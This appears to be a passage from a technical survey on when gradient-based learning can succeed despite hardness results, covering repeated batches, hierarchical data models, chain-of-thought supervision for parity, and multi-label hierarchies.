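Training repeatedly on the same data can have an effect similar to transforming the labels. After a step on an example (x, y), a hidden unit's weights contain a multiple of y · x. If the same example appears again, this shifts the unit's input by the same multiple of y · |x|², where |x|² is about d. On a new example x′, the shift is proportional to x · x′, which is only about √d in size. The second gradient on a reused example therefore depends nonlinearly on y.

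*The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani and colleagues, 2024) proved that two steps on the same batch can be enough to find a hidden direction in d-dimensional inputs. The batch needs order d examples, and some polynomial of the label must correlate with z, the input's component along that direction. In simulations with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples per batch, a single ReLU unit trained on z³ − 3z found the direction in two steps when the batch was reused, but learned nothing when every batch was new. Both methods failed on z⁴ − 6z² + 3, because no function of an even label correlates with z. For such targets, the number of steps needed grows with d.

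This disproved a 2023 conjecture by Abbe and colleagues that reusing data could not reduce the number of examples needed below about d^(L/2) for leap L. Later in 2024, *Neural network learns low-dimensional polynomials with SGD near the information-theoretic limit* showed that SGD can learn such polynomials from little more data than brute force would need.

Transforming the labels does not help with parities whose labels are +1 or −1. Any function T of such a label has the form T(y) = a + by, so it correlates with the same things as y. *When Hardness of Approximation Meets Hardness of Learning* (2020) cites a more general result by Nader Bshouty and Vitaly Feldman that, if the input distribution is fixed, averages of y · g(x) are as useful as any other statistical queries. A new loss or reused data can therefore produce large gains by transforming the labels only if the labels take more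 than two values.

### Hierarchies of symbols

The networks discussed so far have one hidden layer. A common explanation for the success of deeper networks is that each layer combines features from the layer below into more complex ones, such as edges into wheels and wheels into cars.

Francesco Cagnetta and colleagues introduced the *Random Hierarchy Model* in 2024 to study this idea. It generates data as a grammar does, starting from the label, which is a symbol at the top of a tree. One of m possible rules replaces the label with s symbols, rules for the next level replace each of those with s more, and so on for L levels. The learner receives only the label and the d = s^L symbols at the bottom.

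A small example has two levels, with s = 2 and m = 2. At the upper level, "yes" becomes AA or AB, and "no" becomes BA or BB. At the lower level, A becomes 01 or 10, and B becomes 00 or 11. The input 0111 comes from AB, so its label is "yes".

A learner can discover the lower-level rules without ever seeing A or B. Inputs that begin with 01 or 10 always have the label "yes", and those that begin with 00 or 11 always have the label "no". The pairs 01 and 10 predict the same label, which suggests that they come from the same symbol. The learner can then group the pairs, treat each group as a symbol in a shorter input, and repeat the procedure one level up.

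This fails if we change only the upper rules, so that "yes" becomes AA or BB and "no" becomes AB or BA. The label is now the parity of the four bits. Whichever pair comes first, "yes" and "no" are equally likely, so the learner has no basis for grouping the pairs. Two targets can therefore have the same tree and lower-level rules even though only one is easy to learn in this way.

In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove that a deep convolutional network can carry out the procedure for any number of levels. They train the network one layer at a time, starting at the bottom. Each layer divides its input into patches of s symbols, applies a fixed set of random cosine features to each patch, and learns a linear map that predicts the label from the first patch alone. The map's outputs approximate the probability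 of each label given the patch. Patches that come from the same symbol get nearly the same output, and the next layer takes these outputs as its input.

The theorem requires several conditions:

- The learner knows s, so that its patches match the branches of the tree.
- Each symbol has exactly m rules, and no patch can come from two different symbols.
- Every possible patch appears reasonably often.
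- Patches that come from different symbols also predict the label differently, by at least about m^(−l/2) at level l.

Parity violates the last condition. Ren and colleagues show that this condition very probably holds when the rules are random (subject to a mild balance requirement) and m, s and the number of symbols all grow like log d.

A difference of m^(−l/2) takes about m^l examples to detect, so most of the data goes into training the bottom layer. In total, the network needs about m^L examples, multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the other parameters. When the rules are random as above, these factors grow more slowly than any power of d. For m = 4, s = 2 and L = 5, the input has 32 symbols and m^L is 1,024. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated that a shallow network would need about m^(s^L) examples, which in this case is about 10¹⁹. The theorem proves that deep networks succeed,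 but the estimate for shallow networks is supported only by heuristic arguments and experiments.

The training procedure differs from what engineers do. Each layer solves a convex regression problem on its own, whereas in ordinary training all the layers change together. But the data contain no hints about the intermediate symbols, which earlier results on deep hierarchies often needed. (The next section covers training data that do contain such hints.)

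### A condition that every learnable target must meet

In the Random Hierarchy Model, a single patch already predicts the label slightly better than chance. Malach and Shalev-Shwartz conjectured in 2019 that a similar condition is necessary in general, so that gradient descent on a deep network cannot learn a target that a shallow network cannot approximate at all. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues proved part of this conjecture in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* (2021).

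They use the hinge loss, which is 1 for a predictor that always outputs 0. A model *weakly approximates* a class of targets if, for every target in the class, it can achieve a loss of at most 1 − 1/p(n), where p is a polynomial and n measures the size of the problem. The model therefore only has to do slightly better than always outputting 0. Under some technical assumptions, they prove that if networks with two hidden layers cannot weakly approximate a class, gradient descent on a deeper network will hardly reduce the loss in polynomially many steps.

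By a related theorem, some statistical query algorithm can weakly learn a class exactly when some kernel method weakly approximates it. To see why the kernel is necessary, suppose that every query returns the answer it would give for coin-flip labels. The algorithm then makes the same polynomially many queries for every target and outputs the same predictor. If it still succeeds on every target, each target must correlate with one of those queries or with that predictor. The queries and the predictor therefore form a fixed list of features, and a linear predictor over this list beats the trivial one. The argument assumes that all targets share one input distribution, so it does not conflict with the previous section's examples, in which the inputs revealed the hidden bits.

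The tent function shows how restrictive the condition is. On the interval from 0 to 1 it rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0, and two ReLU units can compute it:

t(x) = 2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − 1/2).

A network with 20 hidden layers and only 40 hidden units can apply t twenty times in a row. This produces a zigzag with 2²⁰, or about a million, straight pieces, so a network with one hidden layer would need about a million units to reproduce it. In 2016, Matus Telgarsky used zigzags like this to show that deep networks can represent functions that much shallower ones cannot. Malach and colleagues prove that gradient descent cannot learn these zigzags. Depth is therefore of little use for learning when shallower networks cannot approximate the target even slightly.

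Early progress does not guarantee that gradient descent can learn the whole target. If the label equals x₁ when x₂ = +1 and the parity of 50 other bits when x₂ = −1, a model that predicts x₁ is right 75% of the time, well above chance. But the rest of the target is as hard to learn as any 50-bit parity. The staircase property and the conditions of Ren and colleagues are more demanding because they require a usable signal at every stage of learning.

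### Does every computable function have the right structure?

Some researchers argue that practical targets are learnable because they are compositions of simple parts. Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, calls a function *compositionally sparse* if it can be computed by a network of functions that each take at most k inputs, where k does not grow with the total input size n.

Compositional sparsity makes functions much easier to represent. To approximate a general function of n variables with limited smoothness to within ε, a standard method needs about (1/ε)^n parameters, or 10^1000 for n = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. If the function is composed of parts that each take two inputs, a deep network with the same structure needs only about (1/ε)², or 100, times a factor for the number of parts. Poggio argues that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, because a computer evaluates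 it through a sequence of operations that each act on a few bits.

Compositional sparsity explains why networks of moderate size can represent practical targets, but not why training finds the right weights. Poggio also uses it to explain why optimization remains tractable, because it keeps the number of parameters from growing exponentially. But every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse, including some that training cannot learn. Standard examples are parity, which is a tree of two-input exclusive-ors, and decryption with a secret key.

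According to one of the theorems Poggio lists, local training can learn each part of an efficiently computable function if the data expose the relationships between the parts. For parity, the data would have to include the results of the intermediate exclusive-ors, which plain pairs of inputs and labels do not contain.

A related hypothesis is that deep learning performs a practical form of *program synthesis*, in which it searches for short programs, built from simple steps, that explain the data. The evidence comes mainly from studies of trained networks. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small transformer that had been trained to add two numbers modulo 113 on about 30% of all possible pairs. The network first memorized its training pairs, and much later began to answer the rest correctly. By then, it had learned to represent each number as an angle on a circle and to add the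 angles using trigonometric identities.

This shows that gradient descent can find a compact algorithm that nobody wrote into the network. But there are only 12,769 pairs of numbers modulo 113, and the network trained on thousands of them. In the first SALSA experiments, transformers failed on modular sums of more than two numbers with unknown multipliers. Known methods for searching through all short programs take exponential time, and proponents of the hypothesis acknowledge they can't yet explain how gradient descent would avoid this. The hypothesis describes what a successful network has learned without identifying which programs training can find.

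### Do images and text have this structure?

Real data clearly pass the weakest of these tests. As described earlier, linear predictors over fixed features did far better than guessing on CIFAR10. For text, counting which words tend to follow each other is enough to predict the next word far better than chance. Both kinds of data differ from parity and decryption, for which every simple predictor fails.

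Trained networks also show evidence of hierarchy. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a photograph classifier. They found a car detector that combines the outputs of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, which in turn combine simpler shapes. A wheel on its own makes "car" a more likely label, just as a patch does in the Random Hierarchy Model. But these studies examine networks after successful training, so they cannot show how common such structure is among problems where training fails.

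Antonio Sclocchi and colleagues tested the data more directly in 2025. They added noise to images and texts, then reconstructed them with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise. If the data come from a hierarchy, changing one high-level symbol should alter many neighbouring low-level symbols together. They found such correlated blocks of changes in both images and text. This supports the existence of a hierarchy, but the experiment did not test whether each level predicts the label well enough for training to find that level.

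The theorems also make assumptions that real data do not satisfy. The results on leaps and information exponents require independent bits or Gaussian coordinates, whereas neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated. In the Random Hierarchy Model, every patch has only one meaning and the tree always has the same shape, but in English "bank" can mean the side of a river or a financial institution, and sentences differ in structure. Checking the conditions of Ren and colleagues on photographs would require a list of the true intermediate symbols, which nobody has.

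## Does richer training data, with intermediate steps or many labels, make hard classes learnable?

In the hardness proofs, the learner sees only inputs and their final labels, but practical training data often contain more. A worked solution shows the steps between a question and its answer, and a caption may mention a car's wheels as well as the car. This extra information can make hard classes easy to learn, provided someone who knows the intermediate results supplies it.

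### Parity, two bits at a time

Suppose the label is the parity of bits 1, 4, 6 and 7 of an eight-bit input. For the input 10101101, the parity of bits 1 and 4 is 1, the parity of bits 6 and 7 is 1, and the parity of these two results is 0. An ordinary training example consists of the eight bits and the final 0. With *chain-of-thought supervision*, the example is the sequence 10101101 110, and the network learns to predict each of the last three digits from the digits before it.

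Each new digit depends on only two earlier ones, so a learner can search for one pair at a time instead of all the hidden bits at once. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose the 32 hidden bits from 64, but at most 4,371 pairs of earlier digits at each of the 31 steps. The correct pair always predicts the new digit, while any other pair is right half the time. Thirty random examples are therefore enough to identify the correct pair at every step with probability above 99.9%.

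Gradient descent can find these pairs too. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved this for a simple recurrent network, which reads a sequence one digit at a time. It learns the parity of half the input bits in a polynomial number of gradient steps. During training the network always receives the correct earlier digits (*teacher forcing*), but afterwards it has to use the digits it produced itself. This adds little error, because the probability of a wrong final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps. With 31 steps and an error rate of 0.1% each, it is at most 3.1%.

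Wies and colleagues also trained transformers the size of BERT-base, an early language model, on inputs of 8 to 256 bits. The network learned the task easily when given the intermediate digits, but without them it learned nothing about 32-bit inputs in over two million training steps.

*Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) shows how a one-layer transformer does this. Its attention computes a weighted average of the earlier digits, written as ±1. The average of two digits is 1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, so a fixed function that maps ±1 to 1 and 0 to −1 turns the average into their product. The network only has to learn which two positions to attend to.

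All attention weights start equal. The gradient contains the correlation between each step's correct value and the product of every pair of earlier bits. This correlation is exactly 1 for the right pair and only about 1/√n for other pairs, where n is the number of examples. With slightly more than d² examples of d bits each, a single gradient step is enough to learn the parity.

In Kim and Suzuki's experiments with 100,000 examples and 32 hidden bits among 64, a network trained only on final answers did no better than guessing. Teacher forcing, which gives the network the correct earlier digits during training, solved the problem. A third network had to build on its own earlier digits during training, although the loss still compared every digit with the correct one. Early mistakes spoiled the later steps, and its final answers never beat chance. Kim and Suzuki fixed this by adding a filter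 that blocks each level of the calculation until the previous level gives useful results.

Intermediate steps also help a learner generalize from some parities to others. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) shows that step-by-step examples of about d log d different parities are enough to learn the whole family. For 10 hidden bits among 100, the bound is about 1,150 training parities out of 17 trillion.

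### From parity to other computations

Wies and colleagues extend their theorem to every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. Such a function has a circuit of polynomial size, and the training data list the output of every gate. The theorem covers decryption with a secret key, which no efficient algorithm can learn from final labels alone if the cipher is secure.

This does not contradict the hardness proofs, because Eve cannot produce such data. She knows which bit she encrypted, but not the steps for decrypting it. If Alice published her decryption steps, she would give away the key. In the toy cipher, decrypting a ciphertext with u₁ = 7 involves computing 3u₁ = 21, or 4 modulo 17. Anyone who sees the 7 and the 4 can work out that the secret multiplier is 3.

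*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) gives a general account of when intermediate steps help. In its setting, a rule reads a string and outputs one more symbol. Applying the rule T times produces a chain of T symbols, and the last one is the answer. A chain with all its steps visible amounts to T ordinary labeled examples, each pairing the string so far with the next symbol. An efficient algorithm that fits the rule to clean examples can therefore also fit the chains. If the VC dimension of the class of rules is at most polynomial, this gives an efficient learner for the final answers.

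Linear thresholds show how much this changes. Suppose an unknown rule outputs 1 if

w₁ · (last bit) + w₂ · (second-to-last bit) + b ≥ 0,

and 0 otherwise. Starting from 00, it generates 1, 0, 0, 1. The four steps give the inequalities b ≥ 0, w₁ + b < 0, w₂ + b < 0 and again b ≥ 0. Linear programming finds a solution, such as w₁ = w₂ = −1 and b = 1/2.

If we see only the starting string and the final 1, the three bits in between could form any of eight patterns, each giving different inequalities. A chain of T steps has 2^(T−1) such patterns per example. Negative examples caused the same difficulty in learning intersections of two halfspaces.

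Joshi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn repeated linear thresholds from final answers alone, even if it may output any predictor. This is because repeated thresholds can simulate any constant-depth threshold circuit when the input is suitably encoded, and Kearns and Valiant's cryptographic argument shows that such circuits are hard to learn. For a rule that reads the last d bits, about d² examples contain enough information with or without the intermediate steps, so the steps mainly save computation.

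*Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (2023) had already shown that linear rules trained on intermediate steps can compute anything a Turing machine can. Its rules can change from step to step, and Joshi and colleagues point out that the number of examples needed then grows in proportion to the length of the chain. They construct a class of fixed rules that imitate Turing machines, for which the number of examples needed depends mainly on program length and hardly at all on running time. Training is efficient, but the data must show everything the machine does, including each symbol it writes and each move it makes.

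### Several ways to reach the same answer

These theorems assume that one rule generated all the steps. Real collections of worked solutions come from many people and programs, which may reach the same answers in different ways. In *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers*, Joshi, Magen and colleagues (2026) prove that this variety can make learning hard again, even if every step is correct.

Their first theorem needs only two sources of intermediate steps. Each input comes with steps from one of them, and the learner knows which one. If lattice problems are hard for quantum computers even in subexponential time, or if local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient algorithm learns repeated linear thresholds from these data.

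The proof uses two sources that decrypt the toy cipher in different ways. In this cipher, blocks of values of Alice's number v decrypt alternately to 0 and 1. The first source tests, as before, whether v lies outside each 0-block, and outputs 1 if all its tests output 1. The second tests whether v lies inside each 1-block, and outputs 1 if any of its tests does. When the correct answer is 1, all of the first source's tests output 1, and when it is 0, all of the second source's tests output 0.

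Now suppose the first source explains only the inputs whose answer is 1, and the second only those whose answer is 0. The steps then just repeat the answer, so Eve can write them without knowing the key. A learner that succeeded on such data would break the cipher.

The problem is hard only if it is difficult to predict from an input which source would explain it. If the learner can predict the source, it can train a separate predictor for each one and choose between them. If it can't, it can still produce one attempt per source, and one of these will very probably be correct, but it can't tell which.

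The second theorem covers the case where each example comes from a source chosen at random, regardless of the input, and the learner doesn't know which one. The number of sources has to grow slowly with the size of the problem, though Joshi and colleagues conjecture that two are enough. In the proof, every source tests for the same 1-blocks but lists the results in a different rotation. At most one test succeeds, so the learner sees either all 0s or a single 1 in a random place, which Eve can again imitate. The problem stays hard with any polynomial number of unsorted examples, but a modest number known to come from one source would make it easy.

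Joshi and colleagues show that a learner can sometimes use steps from mixed sources without identifying the source of each, as with parities that have noisy labels. They also give an efficient algorithm for a learner that can choose which examples it wants explained. The learner requests explanations for a small batch from one source, trains a predictor, and then repeats the process, concentrating on the examples that the predictor gets wrong. Boosting combines the predictors from all rounds. The number of explanations needed from each source does not depend on the target accuracy.

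Developers of language models put considerable work into making explanations uniform. Joshi and colleagues cite NuminaMath-CoT, a data set of solutions from school exercises, olympiads and online forums, all converted into one format. Meta's Llama 3 team used a model to judge the style of programming solutions as well as their correctness. Developers have other reasons for taking these steps, so the practice is consistent with the theorems but does not confirm them.

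### Learning without a full set of steps

A network may need intermediate steps only while it learns. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) analyze a simplified transformer that first learns a sparse parity with all the steps shown. Training then removes the steps from the data one at a time, until the network computes the parity directly. Its final weights are computationally hard to find from inputs and final labels alone.

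Tsilivis and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to keep a running total modulo a fixed number over 15 to 25 inputs. Gradually removing the intermediate steps worked better in wide networks than in deep ones of the same size, which suggests that the networks do not carry out just one step per layer. As the networks learned to skip more steps, they became less accurate on sequences drawn from a different distribution.

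Training on a sequence of easier inputs can reveal the intermediate steps of a computation, so the data doesn't need to include them. In *Learn Your Own Thoughts* (2026), a transformer learns the parity of n bits in n phases. In phase k, the first k bits are random and the rest are +1, so the label is the parity of the first k bits. The network passes an internal vector from each phase to the next as an extra input, which lets it combine the previous parity with one new bit.

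This method trains the network on a different distribution from the one it is tested on, which the definition of PAC learning does not allow. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that a class can be learnable from some training distribution but not when the training and test distributions are the same. Tsilivis and colleagues describe a 2026 proposal by Marko Medvedev and others that such a "positive distribution shift" could help reconcile the hardness results with practice. Engineers choose their training data and may choose data that are easier to learn from than data drawn from the task itself.

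Reinforcement learning seems to need even less supervision, because the model generates its own steps and is rewarded only for a correct final answer. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) shows that this works efficiently if correct partial reasoning already gives the model a better chance of reaching the right answer. Parity lacks this structure. If the model guesses the last few steps, its answer is right half the time whether or not the earlier steps were correct, so the reward carries no information about which earlier steps to keep. Joshi, Magen and colleagues note that in practice, reinforcement learning builds on abilities that models acquired earlier from text containing reasoning.

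### Many labels for each example

Images do not usually come with written steps, but they can have many labels. Daniely (2026) considers examples with n labels, each +1 or −1, and assumes that some labels are simple functions of others. In a photograph, simple labels might indicate a curved line or a dark region, and more complex labels might indicate a leaf or a rectangle.

Formally, a *label hierarchy* is a sequence of sets L₁ ⊆ L₂ ⊆ … ⊆ L_r, where L_r contains all n labels. It has two properties:

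- Each label in L₁ is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K in the input coordinates.
- Each label in a later set L_i is the sign of a polynomial of degree at most K in the labels of L_{i−1}.

The polynomials must be at least 1 in absolute value on every relevant input, and their coefficient vectors must have length at most M. The learner is given r, K and M, but not which labels belong to which level.

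Daniely proves that if K is constant, a residual network trained one layer at a time learns all the labels. The number of examples, the size of the network and the training time are polynomial in n, M, the input dimension and 1/ε. In a residual network, each layer adds a correction to its input z:

z → z + W₂ σ(W₁z + b).

Here σ is a fixed nonlinear function. W₁ and b keep their random starting values, and training changes only W₂. Because W₂ starts at 0, untrained layers pass their input on unchanged. Training a layer means fitting a linear predictor over random features of the current predictions, which is a convex problem.

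The first layer learns the labels in L₁, because random features can approximate low-degree polynomials. The labels in L₂ are simple functions of the signs of these predictions, but the predictions may be far from ±1, so the next layers push them closer. Daniely's proof shows that each layer can do at least about as well as applying the polynomial 1.5z − 0.5z³. Applied repeatedly, this polynomial moves a prediction of 0.5 to 0.69, then 0.87, then 0.98. Once the predictions are close enough to ±1, the network can learn L₂, and the process repeats.

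With a million examples, the theorem requires more than 500 layers for each level of the hierarchy. Daniely expects the bounds to be far from optimal.

The theorem applies to any circuit of polynomial size, of any depth, if the data contain a label for every gate. A gate with two inputs is the sign of a polynomial of degree 2, so the gates form a hierarchy with K = 2. Daniely notes that earlier proofs about gradient descent covered only targets computable by circuits of logarithmic depth. As with written steps, the learner can learn even a cryptographic function, because the labels reveal its intermediate values.

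### Where the hierarchy might come from

Expecting a label for every gate is unrealistic, so Daniely's "brain dump" model is used to study whether vaguer hints are enough. It represents a human teacher's brain as a circuit with r layers of d neurons, where each neuron depends on at most K neurons in the previous layer. The target, such as whether a picture shows a car, depends on K neurons in the last layer. The teacher cannot report the values of individual neurons, but can answer many related questions, for example about wheels, windows or dark areas.

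The model represents each answer as a majority vote among k randomly chosen neurons of one layer, some with their signs reversed. A single vote gives little information about any one neuron. With k = 3, a neuron agrees with 75% of the votes it takes part in, after correcting for any sign reversal. But adding up many such votes reveals the neuron, because the influence of the others averages out. The answers about one layer therefore determine its neurons, which in turn determine the answers about the next layer.

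Daniely proves that the answers and the target very probably form a hierarchy if each layer has somewhat more than k²d · log|X| questions, where |X| is the number of possible inputs. For 1,000 neurons per layer, inputs of 1,000 bits and k = 3, this is roughly nine million questions per layer, ignoring constants and other logarithmic factors. Every training example must include all their answers.

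Daniely concludes that supervised learning is "inherently tractable" given the right supervision, because people who can perform a task can also give hints about how to do it. The theorem supports this only if people's labels resemble random votes over all the layers of their reasoning. People may be unable to describe some layers, and a missing layer could be as hard to learn as the whole task.

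Daniely also calls the assumption of complete labels a serious limitation. A picture of a dog might be labeled "dog" but not "animal", and most training examples have only one of their positive labels. Some efficient algorithm can still learn the hierarchy from such data, but whether gradient descent on a neural network can is an open problem.

### How well this fits practice

These explanations fit language models best. The web contains proofs, worked exercises and commented programs, so a model trained to predict each next word of such text receives supervision on the intermediate steps. Daniely suggests that by creating the internet, people unintentionally produced an enormous set of labels ranging from simple to complex. Wies and colleagues also cite direct evidence that intermediate steps help. In a 2022 experiment by Maxwell Nye and others, a language model added eight-digit numbers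 with over 99% accuracy after training on the intermediate calculations, and with about 35% accuracy without them.

Training on a broad mixture of tasks can have a similar effect. In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) gave networks 64 bits, plus four switches that set which of four hidden groups of four bits counted towards the parity. When the training data included each group on its own as well as all four together, 27 of 40 networks with two hidden layers learned the 16-bit parity within two billion examples. When the data contained only the 16-bit task, none of 40 did. Michaud and colleagues suggest that the first layer learns the small parities and the second combines them.

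They call the task "fairly contrived" and say it is unclear how strong such effects are on real problems. In many fields, narrow training data are enough. A self-driving car, for example, does not have to learn from a broad collection of text.

Image classifiers are harder to explain this way. The convolutional networks that did well on CIFAR10 were trained with only one label per picture and none for edges, wheels or fur, so they had to learn intermediate features from the pictures and their final labels. The theorem of Ren and colleagues on deep convolutional networks covers this kind of training, but it assumes that each low-level feature helps predict the final label.

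Written steps are also less complete in practice than in the theorems. People skip steps they consider obvious and rarely write down how they recognized a pattern. Wies and colleagues leave open whether a constant number of intermediate labels could give the same exponential advantage for parity, and Joshi, Magen and colleagues ask a similar question about solutions with missing steps. Daniely proposes testing whether real data with enough labels have a hierarchical structure.
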